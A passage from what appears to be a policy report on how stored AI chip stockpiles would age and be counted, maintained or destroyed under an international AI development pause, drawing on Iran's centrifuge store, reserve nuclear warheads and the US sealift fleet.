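Suppose one party needs 30 days to restart a million H100s and the other needs 120. With 90% of its chips working, the faster party could complete 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the 90 days before the slower one restarts, more than five times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. A difference in how many chips survive storage would have to be very large to matter as much over the same period. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar point about chips with built-in limits on their use. If one side has secretly developed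 ways around the limits, the other may take longer to bypass them on its own chips, which gives the first side time to build a lead.

Technology that leaks from the leader can also help a party catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader that has paused. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it catches up in 12 months, and at first 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader. In the model, computing capacity doubles every six months even while both sides comply, so the follower would need only 5.74 months if it waited until month 24 to resume.

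This shrinking window can undermine an agreement that both sides want. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8. The inputs come from the AI Futures Project's scenario and Gan's own assumptions, so these figures are illustrations, not predictions. The mechanism also applies to stockpiles, as growing computing capacity makes a breakout faster even when neither side has improved its models.

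If production stopped, the window would stop shrinking. With constant computing capacity, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months, however long the pause has lasted. A follower that doubled its computing capacity by opening a perfectly preserved stockpile would catch up in 13 months, or in 14 if half the stored chips had failed. Stored hardware makes so little difference partly because the follower gains mostly by copying, and partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling computing capacity only doubles the pace of research. If an agreement also suppressed copying, hardware and its survival in storage would matter more.

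### When one side stores newer chips

The parties' stockpiles would probably be unequal. The think tank IFP reported that the United States had an estimated five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China in 2025. Forethought puts the American share of Plan A's cold storage at 80% and the Chinese share at 8%. American chips are also likely to be newer because of export controls, so a rule that counted chips would understate the gap.

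If one party stored 100,000 Rubins and the other 100,000 H100s, and 90% of each survived, the Rubins would complete a Grok 4-sized run in 40 days and the H100s in 163. With 8-bit arithmetic, the times would be 9 and 81 days. Even if half the Rubins failed, their owner would still finish well before the other party. The gap would persist under a production ban.

The parties could count H100-equivalents instead of chips. At 8 bits, a party would then need nearly 900,000 H100s to match 100,000 Rubins. This would equalise their computing power but not their breakout times, since the H100s would draw about 1.2 gigawatts and the Rubins only 250 megawatts. If both parties had to build new halls, Finke's figures suggest this would take about a year for the H100s and possibly as little as four months for the Rubins. The owner of the Rubins would then have a head start of up to eight months, even though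 the two stockpiles counted as equal.

Comparing only stored chips could also mislead in the opposite direction. A party that sealed its old chips and kept its newest ones running would seem to have the weaker stockpile, although it could seize the newer chips on the first day of a breakout. Inspectors would need to count all the chips a party could reach and record how soon it could use each group.

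Whether the stockpiles should be equal is harder to decide. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* favours stockpiles that reflect the balance of power before the deal, which the stronger country would find easier to accept. Forethought points out that with such stockpiles China would have little reason to carry out its threat to destroy the running fleets, because the ratio of American to Chinese computing would go from about two to one back to ten to one. But equality is also dangerous in Gan's model, where a follower with as much computing as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Smaller stockpiles on both sides would reduce the absolute threat under either ratio, but they would also be less useful as a hedge, which is why governments wanted to keep the chips.

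## Rules for stored equipment in past agreements and for AI chips

A government that keeps a stockpile as a hedge will want to maintain it, and its rivals will want to limit that maintenance. Governments have faced similar issues with other strategic equipment. Iran stored uranium centrifuges under its 2015 nuclear deal. The United States keeps reserve warheads without tritium, an essential ingredient, and a fleet of cargo ships that seldom leave port.

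### Iran's stored centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) reports that Iran had more than 18,000 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, in November 2013. The nuclear deal that took effect in January 2016 allowed Iran to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, before the deal took effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

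*Annex I*, the deal's technical annex, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), contains the storage rules. The surplus machines went into a hall at the Natanz enrichment plant, along with their pipework, valves and power electronics. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was to monitor the store continuously for 15 years. Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace a failed one, and inspectors had to confirm the failure first. It could not make new IR-1s until the stock had fallen to 500, so the stock would shrink as running machines failed.

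Voûte and Lincy report that in August 2021 Iran was running about 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had thousands more in storage. Neither normal failures nor sabotage seemed to have reduced the total much, they report. But they counted the machines without testing them, so their figures can't be used to calculate a survival fraction.

Iran began installing more centrifuges after the United States left the deal. The IAEA (2019) reported that Iran, in a letter of 8 September, announced it would reinstall piping for 164 IR-2m and 164 IR-4 centrifuges, two newer models. At least 164 of each model had gone into storage under the annex, so the store could have supplied both groups. The IAEA (2021) reported that Iran told inspectors in April 2021 it would add 1,024 IR-1s at Natanz, for a total of 6,084. Sabotage damaged the plant that month, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis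 of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) found that the number of IR-1 groups enriching uranium there had almost fully recovered by November. A large store of spares would explain the quick recovery, though neither 2021 document traces the machines' origin.

By then newer models were overtaking the IR-1. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* lists 7,260 installed IR-1s, each with about a fifth of the output of an IR-2m. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) puts the total for all models at about 20,600. The IR-1s were thus 35% of the machines, but about 10% of the capacity if the newer machines all matched the IR-2m. The institute adds that the IR-1s had a reduced ability to enrich uranium, without giving a cause. Israeli and American air strikes hit the enrichment plants a few months later.

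The American advocacy group JINSA (2022) objected to restoring the Iran nuclear deal on its original terms because Iran could store its advanced centrifuges and quickly redeploy them. About 1,850 were enriching uranium at the time. JINSA estimated that each had 3.7 to 5.8 times the output of an IR-1, so together they matched at least 6,800 IR-1s, more than the 5,060 that Iran would have been allowed to run. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it strictly limited how many chips a party could run but let it store more.

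Monitoring also depended on Iran's continued consent. The IAEA (2023) reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's production and inventory of centrifuges for two years, and that for almost nine months of that time it had no surveillance equipment in place.

Centrifuges are an imperfect guide to accelerators because they break mainly when spinning and have no component comparable to a memory stack. Iran could also build replacement centrifuges itself, while very few countries can make advanced chips. Unlike centrifuges, chips can become more threatening in storage, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, while the work needed to enrich uranium for one bomb stays roughly constant.

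### Reserve warheads without tritium

The United States keeps part of its nuclear stockpile inactive in case a deployed warhead has a fault or relations with a rival suddenly worsen. Technicians remove the tritium from these inactive warheads. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, greatly increases the power of the plutonium core's explosion. Its half-life is 12.3 years, so a sealed container loses about 5.5% of its tritium a year and has 57% left after ten years and 32% after twenty.

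The plutonium core ages far more slowly. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the weapons laboratories' research in 2006 and concluded that the cores of most designs would last at least 100 years. But in 2019 the group urged the government to resume making cores as soon as possible, partly in case the research had missed some kinds of ageing.

To return a reserve warhead to service, technicians have to install fresh tritium, which the United States makes in a commercial power reactor in Tennessee. The country has never had to reactivate the whole reserve in a crisis, so there is no public record of how long that would take or how many warheads would pass inspection.

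Like a nuclear warhead, a stored AI server combines a durable core with short-lived parts. But its owner can buy new coin cells and fans from ordinary suppliers, while producing tritium for a warhead requires a reactor and a specialised extraction plant. No part of an accelerator decays on a schedule that a rival could rely on. An expiring licence would be the closest equivalent, if chips had one. Chips are also easier to test, because the owner can run the whole device without destroying it. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and judges its warheads from dismantled samples, component tests and computer models.

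### The 2019 test of the reserve fleet

In a major war, ships would carry nearly 90% of the equipment of the US Army and Marine Corps, according to Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019). Many of those ships wait in port for years with small maintenance crews. In September 2019 the military ordered 33 of them, without warning, to prepare for sea. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) reports that 27 of them (82%) were ready within five days, just above the 80% target. Six of the 27 had faults that would have delayed a mission, so 21 of the 33 (64%) were ready without such faults.

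Defense News gives a lower figure of 40.7% for the whole fleet of 61 ships. One gets this figure by applying the exercise's 64% success rate to 39 ships, which would mean that the other 22 were already out of action before the order. It can't be a simple count, since 40.7% of 61 is 24.8 ships.

The DoD Inspector General (2020), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that the department had spent $477.8 million on 35 of these ships over three years, about $4.5 million per ship per year, without verifying that they were being kept ready. Replacing or renewing the ships has also been slow. The Navy planned to extend the service lives of 31 vessels but had done so for only six by February 2025 (DoD Inspector General, 2025).

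A ship that passes an activation test may still not be ready for war. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* warns that these activations do not reflect what a ship and its crew would have to do on a mission. Similarly, a 20-minute test of one server does not show whether ten thousand servers can train a model together for a month.

The 64% figure does not apply to chips, because reserve ships sit in salt water and a serious engine fault immobilises a whole ship. If a server breaks, its holder can move the working accelerators to another. RAND's more useful advice is that ships should not have to be ready sooner than the rest of the delivery system. Similarly, there is little point in keeping accelerators ready to run within a week if the building that will power them needs a year.

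### Why surplus chips count as working chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes no allowance for chips that fail in storage. Under Article V, broken, defective and surplus chips count as functional until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision and by methods the technical body has approved. Nobody may salvage or resell components from such hardware without express permission.

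The notes to the article do not discuss ageing, so the reasons for this strictness must be inferred from how the rule would work. The main reason is probably that a party could easily divert chips by falsely reporting that they had failed. If a party with a million stored H100s could write off 2% of them without verification, it could secretly remove 20,000. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, those chips could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours.

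Inspectors would also find it hard to check such reports. A crashed centrifuge is usually visibly wrecked, but an accelerator with a dead memory stack looks the same as a working one, and so does one that its owner has temporarily disabled. Some real failures can also be repaired. A technician might restore an accelerator by replacing one capacitor, or combine working parts from two broken boards. The restriction on salvage covers the second case.

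The unit of measurement also doesn't account for age. The draft defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's specified speed, so an H100 still counts as one H100-equivalent after ten years in a damp warehouse.

Counting dead chips until they are destroyed makes the official count somewhat too high. If 83% of chips still work after ten years, which is the pessimistic estimate, a declared million would contain 830,000 working chips, and a rival that prepared for a million would overestimate the stockpile's capacity by a fifth. That error would do much less harm than letting a party write chips off dishonestly. The rule also gives owners a reason to have dead chips destroyed, because until then they must keep guarding them and listing them in a register that the draft requires parties to update every 90 days.

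The rule could be relaxed for parts that would contribute little to breakout. Ordinary memory modules and storage drives from an old server could go to a hospital or a bank without making forbidden training easier. The draft already allows the technical body to authorise such exceptions.

### Preserving the stockpile or leaving it to decay

Article V has no rules for maintaining chips in storage. The assessment of the options below is this report's own, based on the evidence on ageing and the three precedents, and the figures are illustrative.

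Humidity control is the easiest form of maintenance for a rival to accept. It is cheap, needs few visits and prevents corrosion that could ruin accelerators unpredictably. It also leaves the owner with more working chips, but for a large stockpile this is unlikely to shorten breakout time by more than a few weeks.

Spare parts matter more. In the earlier ten-year example, 27% of servers started without repairs and 81% started with new fans, power supplies and coin cells. Iran's spares kept permitted machines running, so inspectors could release one spare for each confirmed failure. But nothing runs in a sealed stockpile, so spares kept beside it would only speed up a restart. An agreement could reasonably require the holder to keep such parts elsewhere, or to keep only what its permitted-use chips need.

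Power-on tests are the most valuable form of maintenance for the holder and the hardest to supervise. They identify bad boards, restore the insulation in old capacitors and give staff practice at restarting the equipment. But a party could also use them to run forbidden computations. Under MIRI's assumptions, a party that connected a million H100s and ran them for 20 minutes would perform more than 10^24 FLOP. The holder would therefore have to test the chips in small batches without network links. A batch of 16 H100s would perform only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in 20 minutes, one five-hundredth of the amount at which MIRI's draft requires approval.

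If the parties only want to know how the stockpile is ageing, they can test a random sample of chips. A sample of 300 would show whether failures were common. The inspectors should choose the sample, because the holder might pick its worst boards to make the stockpile look weak, or its best to deter an attack. Both sides should see the results. The tests would reassure the holder that its hedge still worked, while leaving the failed chips unrepaired.

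The alternative, which appeals to a rival, is to seal the stockpile and forbid all maintenance. But ageing does the least damage to the accelerators, which matter most. Most of them would probably stay sound while the fans, batteries and power supplies deteriorated. A ban on maintenance would also encourage the holder to hide spare parts, and an old coolant loop or battery could damage the building. A rival that accepted neglect instead of destruction would be relying on a process that neither side can control or measure.

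The Iran deal has a better model for parties that want to disable equipment without destroying all of it. Its annex required Iran to remove the rotors from one group of IR-1 centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant and inject epoxy resin into the pipes. Iran also had to fill the openings of a reactor vessel with concrete. The equivalent for a stockpile of accelerators might be to destroy the servers' main boards and network switches under supervision. A party that broke out of the agreement would then have to make or buy replacements, and inspectors could estimate how long that would take more easily than they could estimate the effect of ten years in damp storage.

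### Destruction by age or generation

Some arms agreements have set dates for getting rid of old equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships each country had to scrap. The treaty also generally let countries replace a battleship 20 years after its completion. An AI agreement could require owners to destroy each chip a fixed number of years after manufacture, or to destroy whole generations of chips by set dates.

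A rule based on generations would be simpler to check than one based on age. An inspector can tell an A100 from an H100 by looking at the board, whereas two H100s made three years apart may differ only in their serial numbers. But a generation can cover several years of production, so one deadline could remove most of one country's stockpile and little of another's. Age limits would spread the losses more evenly, provided manufacturers' records were reliable.

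Both rules start with the least useful chips, which is a serious weakness when capacity grows rapidly. Suppose a stockpile has the same mix of ages as the world's chips after a period in which capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. Chips less than a year old then make up 60% of its capacity, chips one to two years old 24%, chips two to three years old 9.6%, and older chips 6.4%. The table compares destroying the oldest of these four groups each year with destroying a quarter of the capacity each year. The stockpile starts with a capacity of one million H100-equivalents, 90% of which works. The times are for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exclude the restart delay.

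| Years after sealing | Capacity left, oldest first | Computing time | Capacity left, equal quarters | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16 days | 100% | 16 days |
| 1 | 94% | 17 days | 75% | 22 days |
| 2 | 84% | 19 days | 50% | 33 days |
| 3 | 60% | 27 days | 25% | 65 days |
| 4 | None | – | None | – |

After two years under the first plan, owners have destroyed half of the age groups but added only three days to the breakout time. Counting destroyed generations would suggest steady progress, even though most of the danger would remain until the last deadline. A schedule measured in H100-equivalents would avoid this, because owners would have to include newer chips from the start.

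Deadlines can also slip. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy their declared weapons in stages by 2007, but the United States did not finish until 2023. Much of the delay occurred because poisonous agents are hard to destroy safely. Shredding circuit boards is far easier, so a party that missed a deadline for chips would have a weaker excuse.

### The holder's doubts and the rival's fears

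If stored chips are not tested, ageing can reduce a stockpile's value as a hedge more than it reduces the threat that a rival perceives. The holder needs to know that enough chips will work when it needs them, so it has to plan for many to fail. The rival could suffer badly if it underestimated the stockpile, so it has to plan as if every chip works. This argument, too, is an inference and does not come from the agreements or the draft.

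Two cautious governments can plan around very different timelines for the same stockpile, because one sees it as a threat and the other as a hedge. For example, if the stockpile is 100,000 H100s and the training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rival assumes that all the chips work and that the holder can restart them in 30 days, so it prepares for a breakout in 176 days. The holder assumes that half the chips have failed and that the restart takes 120 days, so it plans on 413 days.

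A rival is likely to count stored equipment by its output in operation, as JINSA did for the centrifuges that would go into storage when it objected to the Iranian store. The holder may not know how much of its stock still works until it tries to use the equipment. In the sealift exercise, the military learned how many of its ships could sail only by ordering them to sea.

This asymmetry could help negotiators. A government that doubts its stored chips still work loses less by giving them up, while its rival gains nearly as much from their destruction as it would have when they were first stored. If both governments have untested stockpiles, each may worry more about the other's chips than it values its own, and a deal to destroy both stockpiles becomes more attractive over time.

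But the same doubts could tempt a nervous holder to test its chips in secret, or to break out of the agreement early, while it still trusts the chips. Early breakout is the worse danger, because even slow ageing would put the holder under pressure to act before its chips fail. Sharing results from sample tests would reduce this danger, but would also make the holder more confident in its stored chips as a hedge.

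The two estimates would probably be closer than in the example. The component studies and dormancy calculations suggest that far more than half the chips would survive, and the holder's engineers could read them as well as anyone. An agreement also couldn't easily prevent the holder from learning how well chips survive storage. MIRI's draft lets people keep fewer than 16 H100s without monitoring, so a government could store 15 for ten years and then switch them on. If they all worked, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 18% of similar chips had failed. The restart would remain the larger uncertainty, because a test of 15 chips would not show how long it takes to reconnect 100,000.

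### Owners and the later value of their chips

Destroying working accelerators would be expensive, and their owners would resist it. A million H100s cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, and customers have agreed to rent chips older than the H100 until 2029. Scher and colleagues expect that the American government could use eminent domain to centralise privately owned chips if it paid appropriate compensation. Destruction would presumably require at least as much compensation, because owners can still earn money from chips that have been moved to another building.

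Owners could also argue that destroying the chips would be premature. The notes on If Anyone Builds It express optimism that existing chips could be retrofitted for secure remote monitoring within one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them. Chips that looked too dangerous to run in the agreement's first year might then be safe to use for medical research or ordinary business in its fifth, if they had not been destroyed.

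Staged destruction partly answers this objection. The parties could agree that if a secure retrofit became available, any chips still in storage would return to monitored use instead of being destroyed. If the retrofit became available after three years, a schedule that destroyed the oldest chips first would have preserved 60% of the original capacity, and one that destroyed equal quarters would have preserved 25%. Owners would also have time to arrange replacements, and governments could spread the compensation over several budgets.

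The plan that keeps the most chips for civilian use also leaves the most for a breakout. Every extra year gives owners another chance to lobby for a delay, and their incentive would grow if a production ban made the remaining chips scarcer. Scher and colleagues raise a related concern that moving chips into monitored facilities in stages could give states more opportunities to hide some of them. Destroying a large share of the newer chips in the first year would limit these risks, but owners would fight hardest to keep those chips.
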